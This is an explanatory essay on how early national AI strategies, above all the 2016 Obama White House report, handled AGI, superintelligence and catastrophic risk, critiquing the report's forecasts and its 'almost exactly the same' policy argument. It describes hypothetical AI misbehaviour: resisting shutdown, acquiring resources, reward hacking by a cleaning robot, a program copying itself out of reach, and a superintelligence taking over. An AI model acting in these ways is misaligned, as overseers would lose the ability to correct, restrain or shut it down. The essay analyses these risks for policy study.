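# Artificial General Intelligence and Catastrophic Risk in National AI Strategies, 2016–2020

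## What the first strategies were and what had been said about AI risk by 2016

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to get it: which research it will fund, which industries it will support, how it will train people and open up data, and what rules it thinks necessary. The first strategies appeared in 2016. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) cites a study of 34 of them from October 2016 to January 2020.

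Most of the drafters had ordinary concerns. *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, sorted the stated aims into five groups: research, data, the ethics of algorithms, governance and public services. Research and data were the most widely shared. A few governments and parliaments also considered the more unusual question of whether machines might one day match people at every kind of thinking, escape human control and cause catastrophic harm. By 2016, famous people had put that question on front pages, and thousands of researchers had signed a letter that touched on it.

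### The terms

Nearly all AI in 2016 was narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks and cannot apply their skill to other tasks. A spam filter, for example, may sort email better than any clerk but cannot read a contract.

According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), John McCarthy's 1955 phrase "artificial intelligence" originally referred to machines that could think, learn and reason as people do. Building them proved very hard, and over the decades researchers turned to solving one type of problem at a time. In 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book about returning to the original aim. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) acknowledges. Researchers have never agreed on a precise definition of it.

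Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way and calls it hypothetical. A single program that could keep a firm's accounts, then learn to draft its contracts, then plan a chemistry experiment, without anyone rebuilding it, would be a step towards AGI.

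Some governments wrote of "weak" and "strong" AI instead, older terms that confuse the discussion of risk. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023) describes strong AI as including consciousness, intentions and perhaps even emotions. The argument that AI could be dangerous requires none of these. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to that argument purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. A minister who dismisses the idea of conscious machines has therefore not yet addressed the risk.

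A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, take this definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. A machine that was a better scientist, general, investor and diplomat than anyone alive would meet the definition, but a chess program does not, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

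One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than itself, and the process could repeat. The website History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. For example, an AI programmer might take a month to write its improved successor, which might then take a week to write the next.

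Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, engineers might try to switch off a trading program and find that it has copied itself onto computers they cannot reach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, similarly describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

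In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explained why an AI system might resist shutdown without any malice. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including its own shutdown. For many tasks, it also has a reason to gather resources. They also used "control" in a more modest sense, for the driver who takes the wheel back from an automated car or the officer who supervises a weapon. First-wave drafters often wanted human control in this second sense, so a requirement that a soldier approve each strike is not evidence that anyone had thought about AGI.

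An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues some goal of its own by taking over the land and energy people need to survive, so that they die out. Catastrophic risk is the wider category and covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it. If a faulty narrow system shut down a continent's electricity for a winter, many thousands of people might die, but humanity would survive. Catastrophe therefore does not require AGI, and a text on AI in power grids or nuclear command may deal with catastrophic risk without mentioning AGI.

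The usual argument for existential risk has four steps: someone builds AGI, it leads to superintelligence, people lose control of the result, and the loss is permanent. A government could doubt any step, and those that discounted the argument mostly doubted that AGI would be built or thought it was too far off to matter.

### Who wrote the documents, and with what authority

Reviewers tend to group documents about a country's AI plans together, whoever issued them. Tjondronegoro's list of fourteen national strategies includes a plan from the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, another from three German federal ministries, and a report by the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani and his team, written at the French prime minister's request. The Canadian entry comes from the Information and Communications Technology Council, a not-for-profit body outside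 government. Several of the fourteen date from 2021, after the first wave.

These texts differ in how binding they are. A strategy issued by a ministry or cabinet states policy. It is rarely law, and the next government can drop it, but it guides officials' work and budgets.

A parliamentary report gives the conclusions of legislators, who hear witnesses and make recommendations. In Britain, the government normally has to reply in writing to a select committee's report, but it may reject every recommendation. A committee's warning about superintelligence therefore shows that legislators took the argument seriously, while the government's reply shows whether ministers accepted it.

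An expert group's guidelines are the experts' own advice, even if a public authority appointed them, paid for their meetings and put its logo on the cover. For example, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the advisory panel of the later *International AI Safety Report*, yet Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Reports like Villani's fall between advice and policy, since a head of government can adopt some of the proposals in a speech the next day and not act on the rest.

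Even a cabinet's own strategy has to be read with some caution. The Brookings analysts treated national plans as signals, some deliberate, some inadvertent, and not all true. Governments write these plans partly to attract investors and engineers, so the plans are unlikely to discuss extinction frankly. The absence of such discussion is weak evidence of what officials privately believed.

### How the argument reached officials

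Computer scientists had discussed runaway machine intelligence long before government ministries had reason to pay attention. In 2008–09 the main American professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Russell and colleagues quote its subgroup on control, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still thought more research worthwhile. This combination of doubt about the scenario and support for studying it persisted for a long time.

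The public phase began in the spring of 2014, when Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the release of the film *Transcendence* to publish an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the long-term problem.

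Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* a few months later. Brundage (2015) summarises its core argument in a journal review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom first claims that intelligence and goals are independent. More or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not pursue anything we would recognise as worthwhile. He also claims that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Together, these claims imply that a superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals is dangerous by default. Brundage thought this argument was enough to refute the view that people could go on ignoring the subject.

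The critics Brundage cites mostly disputed how fast the process would be. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across many people and firms, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and its later rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, who would later chair the *International AI Safety Report*, suggested that rising complexity might block further progress in machine intelligence. Newspaper rebuttals were cruder and pointed to how limited AI still was. Brundage answered that Bostrom had allowed for decades of delay and was concerned with how long the safety work itself might take.

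Brundage found the book's closing chapters on society and strategy lucid but abstract, with few concrete suggestions. An official convinced by the book would still not have known what to put in a bill.

Most people encountered the argument through news headlines. On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". Kedmey (2014) highlighted another of his lines in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. More importantly for governments, Musk also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). In December, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported Hawking's warning that full AI could mean the end of the human race.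 The article also included the view of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a fairly long time.

Researchers then tried to make the discussion calmer. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, gathered academics and company scientists in San Juan without press. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes sessions on jobs, law and how to create human-level AI, and one titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers. Every speaker is listed under a university or company, and none under a ministry.

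An open letter followed, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hawking, Musk, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI also signed, though neither shared Bostrom's fears. The text had to be mild for all of them to sign it. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its strongest demand is that AI systems "must do what we want them to do".

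The longer agenda attached to the letter, by Russell and colleagues, did cover superintelligence and made a modest case for funding research on it. They wrote that few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, and that a non-negligible chance justifies some research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for such a programme, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

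In the best-known letter on long-term AI risk, the signatories recommended research and did not ask governments for a law, an agency or a treaty. Some governments later left long-term risk to scientists, which was roughly what the letter had proposed.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one in Seoul. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had expected such a win to take another decade. Within days the South Korean government promised about a trillion won for AI research. The match was mixed evidence about AGI. Progress had been faster than forecast, which was what Bostrom's readers worried about, but AlphaGo could play only Go. Officials who drew up plans in the following months could treat the win as a reason to move quickly on AI without seeing it as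 a sign of danger. The White House published its report on the future of AI that October.

### Six ways of treating the subject

Drafters of first-wave documents dealt with AGI and catastrophe in six ways. The examples are invented.

| Treatment | What the drafters did | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | They wrote nothing about AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or AI catastrophe. | Eighty pages on data, skills and hospitals, in which a full search finds none of these subjects. |
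| Exclusion by definition | They defined AI, or the scope of the document, as narrow AI, so that AGI dropped out without argument. | "In this strategy, AI means software that performs specific tasks." |
| Explicit discounting | They named AGI or superintelligence and said that it should carry little weight in present policy. | "General AI is decades away and should not distract us from today's problems." |
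| Referral to research | They assigned long-term risk to researchers and attached no rule, duty or institution to it. | "Universities should study the safety of highly advanced systems." |
| AGI as a goal | They presented general AI as something the country should try to build. | "By 2035 our laboratories will lead the world in general AI." |
| Acknowledged concern | They accepted loss of control or AI catastrophe as a real possibility that deserves a government's attention. | "A system beyond human control could do irreversible harm, and ministers should prepare for it." |

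One document can fall under several of these categories. A ministry might set general AI as a goal in one chapter and ask universities to study its dangers in another. A committee might call superintelligence remote but still ask someone to monitor developments.

Silence on AGI is the hardest treatment to establish because it requires searching the whole text, in the original language where possible, for more than the term "AGI". Drafters also wrote of "strong", "general", "universal" or "human-level" AI, of the singularity, and of machines that surpass people. False matches are also common, such as "general" in "attorney general" and "control" in "export control".

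Drafters who explicitly discounted AGI gave a judgement about it, while those who excluded it by definition did not. Drafters who wrote only that their plan concerned narrow systems may have thought AGI impossible, distant or another department's responsibility, and the text doesn't show which. If they wrote that AGI was too remote to matter, they made a claim that events could prove wrong.

### The main documents, 2016–2020

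Both American documents of October 2016 came out on the same day (Kirkpatrick, 2016, *The White House sizes up the future of artificial intelligence*). The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed in December. The State Council issued the Chinese plan in July 2017, though Tjondronegoro dates it to June.

- 12 October 2016: White House, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*
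- 12 October 2016: White House, *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*
- 12 October 2016: House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*
- 20 December 2016: White House, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*
- March 2017: Government of Canada, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*
- July 2017: State Council of China, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*
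- March 2018: Villani and his team, France, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*
- 16 April 2018: House of Lords committee on AI, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*
- 25 April 2018: European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*
- 26 April 2018: British government, *AI Sector Deal*
- June 2018: NITI Aayog, India, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*
- June 2018: British government, reply to the House of Lords committee
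- November 2018: German federal government, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*
- 11 February 2019: President of the United States, executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*
- 8 April 2019: European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*
- June 2019: White House, updated research and development plan
- June 2019: Government of Japan, *AI Strategy 2019*
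- October 2019: President of Russia, *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*
- November 2019: Government of Singapore, *National AI Strategy*
- 19 February 2020: European Commission, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*

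## The Obama White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is mostly about drones, self-driving cars, job training, open data and biased sentencing software. Pages 7 and 8 discuss whether machines might one day surpass people and wipe them out. The report concludes that this possibility should have little effect on policy for now, and gives reasons.

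### How officials wrote it

The Council coordinates science policy across the federal government. Its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, formed in May 2016, developed the report. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, and from seven offices of the president's staff. The Council's Committee on Technology reviewed the draft and agreed with it. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the cover letter. The report's judgements on general AI are therefore those of the executive branch, though its 23 recommendations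 were not binding.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the public side of the work. Between 24 May and 7 July it held five workshops with universities and other partners. These covered law and governance (Seattle), social good (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended.

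Several speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and Amodei spoke in Pittsburgh. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If engineers reward the robot for finding no mess, it may disable its own vision, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The drafters copied out five problems of this kind and treated them as practical engineering. Bostrom's readers would have recognised the underlying worry that a machine may do what its designers asked for instead of what they wanted.

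### What the public told them

On 27 June, OSTP also invited written comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which allowed respondents 2,000 words and less than four weeks. The legal news site JD Supra listed "safety and control issues" among the topics. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September.

Anyone could respond to OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the first of the collected answers come from a varied group. One person sent three comments and a student sent the same comment twice, so there were fewer than 161 respondents. One citizen asked whether officials had seen *Terminator* and worried that a machine might understand that people could turn it off and not want that to happen. Russell and colleagues had made a similar point about shutdown in technical language.

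The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* contains excerpts from fourteen responses on safety and long-term outcomes. MIRI chose them for their subject, so they don't show how common concern was among the 161 responses, but they cover a wide range of opinion.

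Among those who were worried, Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics on which it thought work could begin. One was interruptibility, or designing a learning system so that it has no incentive to resist when people stop it. Andrew Critch of MIRI complained that machine-learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens, a habit Critch thought unsuitable for superintelligent machines. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recalled that I. J. Good had once valued an ultraintelligent machine as worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, though Good was unsure whether that value was positive or negative.

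Others dismissed these concerns. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and high-school debating clubs. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI had in effect answered Day in another submission, which said the concern was that a system may pursue its programmed goals too well, whether or not it is sentient. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It nevertheless wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings.

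Commenters who feared that AI threatened humanity and those who scoffed at the idea made similar policy requests. Soares asked for technical research and recommended against broad regulation. The National Science and Technology Council found that commenters generally also thought broad regulation of AI research or practice inadvisable "at this time". This agreement probably helped to shape the report's central argument.

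### The passage on general AI

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* first describes remarkable progress in narrow AI, citing games, translation, driving and image recognition. Footnote 12 gives a technical reason for doubting that this progress would lead to general AI. It describes narrow AI as a set of separate problems, which engineers solve with a common toolkit plus some methods specific to each problem. The need for these specific methods had made it infeasible to generalise any single solution.

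*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* called general AI a "notional future AI system" and defined it by its behaviour across the full range of cognitive tasks. This definition avoided the Chamber of Commerce's confusion about consciousness. The report said that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow from general AI, and that many decades of attempts to expand narrow systems into general ones had made little headway.

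*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". It attributed this view to a consensus of private-sector experts, with which the Committee on Technology agreed, but cited no survey or document for it. Footnote 14 was less definite, giving a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only fourteen years off, some experts clearly did not share the consensus.

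The rest of footnote 14 warns against optimism. It cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade. It took forty years. The report calls it "tempting but incorrect" to infer broad abilities from success at one task, a reasonable caution in the year of AlphaGo. Simon's forecast is an awkward example, though, because he was wrong only about the date.

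In footnote 15, the report called an intelligence explosion far from certain and perhaps impossible. It also said that machine intelligence could plausibly keep rising gradually "even after surpassing human intelligence". This is an objection to the speed of the process, and it leaves open the possibility that machines will overtake people.

Felten later wrote a series of articles against the idea of a technological singularity, which Boing Boing recommended in *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018). His *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* pointed out that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero. For example, if machine intelligence doubled in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, it would pass every finite level within two years. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this and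 saw virtually nothing in nature or human affairs that grows faster than exponentially. The mathematics is right, but the argument for danger does not depend on infinite growth, since a quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a worst case in which superintelligent machines might exceed humanity's ability to understand or control them. If they gained control of enough vital systems, they could cause havoc and leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The report associates this scenario with science fiction and with "influential industry leaders". It attributes a more optimistic view to "many researchers", in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates and "are designed to operate safely and ethically".

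That division of opinions is unfair, since Russell and Bostrom were academics and the report itself cites a survey by Bostrom on page 23. The more optimistic picture is also not really a rival forecast, because people who worried about superintelligence also wanted machines that operate safely. They argued that nobody yet knew how to design such machines.

The Committee explicitly discounted long-term worries about superintelligence, judging that they "should have little impact on current policy". It referred them to research instead, calling for investment in work on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". At the end of the passage, the Committee softened its judgement, writing that prudence called for some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but that this should not be "the main driver" of AI policy. This concedes more than the opening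 judgement, because a concern can have a good deal of influence on policy without being its main driver.

### "Almost exactly the same" policies

The drafters' main argument does not depend on their forecast. They claimed that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. In full, the argument runs like this:

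1. If superintelligence will be dangerous, the government should now deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term ones.
2. If superintelligence will not be dangerous, the government should now do almost exactly the same.
3. So learning which of these is true would change almost nothing that the government does now.
4. So the fears should have little impact on current policy.

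The argument is attractive because it supports the same policy whether the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone is high or low. Officials from twenty agencies therefore did not have to agree on that chance, which they might never have done.

The argument works only if the government should adopt the same policies now whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. Some measures, such as making software harder to hack, are worth taking in either case. Others would be useful only against a dangerous superintelligence but can wait without loss until the danger is clearer. The argument fails if even one worthwhile measure is useful only in the dangerous case and has to start early.

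Suppose that a programme costs $100 million, has to begin twenty years before it is needed, and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if the fears are justified. It is worth funding if the chance of needing it is greater than one in 10,000, so an official who wants to reject it has to argue about the probability. The probability also affects how much to spend. A government might fund some safety research whether or not it believed in the danger, but ten times as much if it did, and the extra nine-tenths would be useful only if the danger were real.

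Research on controlling AI mostly supports the report. A week before its publication, Seth Baum (2016) pointed out that near-term and long-term concerns often have the same solution. Society may want drones that target terrorists without killing civilians, and may later want a superintelligence that trades shares without physically attacking anyone. In both cases engineers have to prevent harmful side effects of pursuing a goal, and nobody had solved that problem.

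Some research fits this argument less well. Critch wanted a theory that would let people reason about a superintelligent machine before they switched it on. Such a theory would do little for drones, so it is useful mainly if superintelligence is dangerous, and work on it needs to start early because it might take decades. The drafters could reply that they had asked for longer-term research and that this is why they wrote "almost", but none of their 23 recommendations is specifically for research on controlling superintelligence. Recommendation 13 is for more basic and long-term AI research in general, and Recommendation 19 is for the professions to build up AI safety engineering.

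An international agreement to slow down is a much harder case for them. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a July 2026 proposal for a deal between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Its supporters also expect it to help with job losses and concentrated power, but those benefits also depend on the assumption that AI would otherwise advance extremely fast. The deal would delay useful products for little gain if AI stayed narrow, but it might matter more than anything else a government could do if the fears are justified. It also needs an early start, because governments would have to agree on what to limit and how inspectors could check it, and rivals would need reasons to trust the results. Such an agreement meets both conditions, so the two lists of policies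 do not match.

The best defence of the report is that nobody could have written a treaty restricting general AI in 2016. Researchers did not know which methods would lead to general AI, so negotiators would not have known what to count, and a premature treaty might have restricted the wrong machines. At that stage, government could usefully hire technical experts, talk to foreign governments and keep track of the field. The report recommended all three, and each was worthwhile for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Even MIRI, which took extinction seriously, was asking for research rather than regulation.

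*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also reported a strict principle that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot achieve justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. This principle would satisfy most of the people who were worried about general AI if it were applied there. None of the report's recommendations made the principle a general duty for developers.

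On this defence, the government does the groundwork first and adds special measures as the danger gets closer. That is sensible if the warning comes early enough. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and the first clear signs of general AI appear five years before general AI itself, a government that waits for those signs will finish the treaty five years too late. The defence depends on how long officials had and whether they would notice the signs.

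### Twenty years, or an even chance by 2040?

In the cover letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed humans' broadly applicable intelligence in the next 20 years (by 2036). But on page 23, the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey in which half the respondents thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of human-level general AI by 2040.

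Müller and Bostrom had run that survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They sent 549 invitations across four groups and received 170 replies (31 percent). The years below are medians, and the last column shows the average probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, or existential catastrophe.

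| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
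| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The survey contains no figure for 2036, but one can be estimated from its medians, which are 10 percent by 2022 and 50 percent by 2040. A straight line between those points rises about 2.2 percentage points a year and reaches about 41 percent by 2036. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival instead gives 43 percent.

Müller and Bostrom used "very likely" for a probability of 90 percent, so "very unlikely" should mean about 10 percent. A probability of 40 percent is too high to call "very unlikely."

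Several things soften the conflict, most importantly who answered. People at the AGI conferences, who were committed to building general AI, supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median of 2040 is also the overall median. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The same straight-line calculation for the most-cited authors gives a chance of about 28 percent by 2036, which is still well above "very unlikely", but the gap is smaller.

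The survey also set a lower bar than the drafters did. A machine could do most professions as well as a typical worker and still not match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The drafters obscured this difference by describing the survey as being about "human-level General AI". Respondents disagreed widely, and the average year for an even chance was 2081, far later than the median, because a few people gave very distant dates. Holdren and Smith's view was not eccentric, since at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41 percent of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said they never would.

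A footnote in the report cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is a reason to distrust the survey, but it counts equally against a confident statement about the next twenty years. On the evidence it cited, the report could fairly have called general AI by 2036 uncertain and, on balance, improbable, but "very unlikely" was too strong.

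*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports two other results of Müller and Bostrom's survey imprecisely. It states that 80 percent of respondents believed human-level general AI would eventually arrive, but Müller and Bostrom do not give that figure. The closest figure they give is the 16.5 percent who answered "never" when asked in which year the chance would reach 90 percent. Someone can doubt that the chance will ever be that high without ruling general AI out, and only 4.1 percent thought it would never reach 50 percent.

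The report omitted the survey's other result. Across all groups, respondents put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31 percent on average, a figure Müller and Bostrom included in their abstract. Even the most-cited authors, a more sceptical group, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8 percent. These estimates are uncertain because the sample was small and skewed, but so are the estimated dates. Officials who cited the survey on when general AI might arrive had no evident reason to leave out its findings on the possible consequences.

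### Three signs of approaching AGI

During the workshops and meetings, officials asked researchers how government could recognise that general AI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three kinds of milestone.

Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until a single system could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks. Their example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Such a robot would have to vacuum and also deal with a spilled drink, a pile of clothes and a toy under the sofa.

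Others thought the sign to watch for was the unification of methods. AI in 2016 used separate techniques for separate jobs, and they looked for a single method that could replace the several engineers had previously needed in a field.

A third group expected general AI to come from solving particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to new ones. For example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

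These milestones fit well with footnote 12. The report described a chasm because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. If one method began to serve many applications, or skills began to transfer, that reason would no longer hold, and officials would know to reconsider.

However, the list was a weak warning system. It had no dates or thresholds, and the researchers disagreed about which path led to general AI. The housecleaning robot is a particularly doubtful sign because it needs physical dexterity as well as intelligence. The report defined general AI by cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet that definition before any robot could clean a house.

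Three recommendations dealt with monitoring. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee would follow developments in AI, update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and report regularly to senior officials, and to the public "when appropriate". Under Recommendation 11, the government would watch progress in other countries. Under Recommendation 12, companies would keep the government informed, including about the likelihood of reaching milestones soon.

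Monitoring for general AI has to start early and is useful mainly if the fears are justified, so here the report acted on a concern it had discounted. But it did not say what anyone should do when a milestone was reached. It also relied on companies to volunteer what they knew, although it acknowledged that monitoring might become more difficult if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. The subcommittee did survive the change of president, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, still listed it in autumn 2018.

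### Obama's interview and two opposite reactions

Obama discussed the same question in *Wired*, which he was guest-editing. According to MIT News, he chose to talk about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and the magazine published the conversation online on 12 October, the day the report came out.

Obama's remarks, as MIRI quoted them, follow the report closely. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He mentioned talking to people like Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligence, and he thought it somewhat prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He said that if people could see it coming over three decades or five, "our kids, or our grandkids" could figure it out.

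Obama thus stated an assumption that the drafters had left implicit. He expected general AI to come slowly and in plain view, which would make it reasonable to leave most of the work to a later generation. He allowed that it might never come but did not mention that it might come quickly. By November 2023, he wanted the leading AI companies to disclose their safety protocols, as Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* shows.

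MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable, even though it told officials to give MIRI's main concern little weight. This makes sense because MIRI had wanted research and no broad regulation, and the report agreed on both. The report also described the intelligence explosion without mockery and cited a paper on AI forecasting that MIRI counted as its own. Many people still regarded MIRI's subject as science fiction, so a page of serious discussion from the White House was progress for the small institute.

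Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, took the opposite view. The White House report had stated that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought it should instead be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He expected machines to eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He also expected intelligence to become something that money could buy, so that ordinary humans would no longer understand the most important policy discussions, let alone take part in them. He had argued in a 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, that the public should have democratic control over the development of AI.

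Hibbard suspected that officials knowingly understated the impact to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the report's mention of human extinction. His complaint about the recommendations is stronger. The report recommended transparency for certain state and local systems funded by federal grants, while Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. He accepted that openness could help people with bad intentions, and proposed that governments look for powerful AI systems much as they look for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

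To show why disclosure mattered, Hibbard pointed to Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in software that it protected as a trade secret. That case involved no superintelligence, so a duty to disclose would have been useful whether or not the long-term fears were justified. By the report's own reasoning, such a duty should have been among the policies to consider immediately. For the companies building the most advanced systems, the report recommended only voluntary updates, in Recommendation 12.

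## United States research plans, hearings and orders, 2016–2020

The White House report of October 2016 referred the dangers of superintelligence to researchers. Its companion volume, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), published the same day, set out which research the government should fund. Much of the plan covers data, robots, computer chips and tools that help people work with AI, and one paragraph, on page 30, discusses machines that rewrite their own software.

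An interagency task force wrote the plan. Its co-chairs were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The task force had instructions to focus on areas where industry was unlikely to invest. Long-term safety is one such area, since a company that solved the problem might help its rivals as much as itself.

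### General AI as something to build

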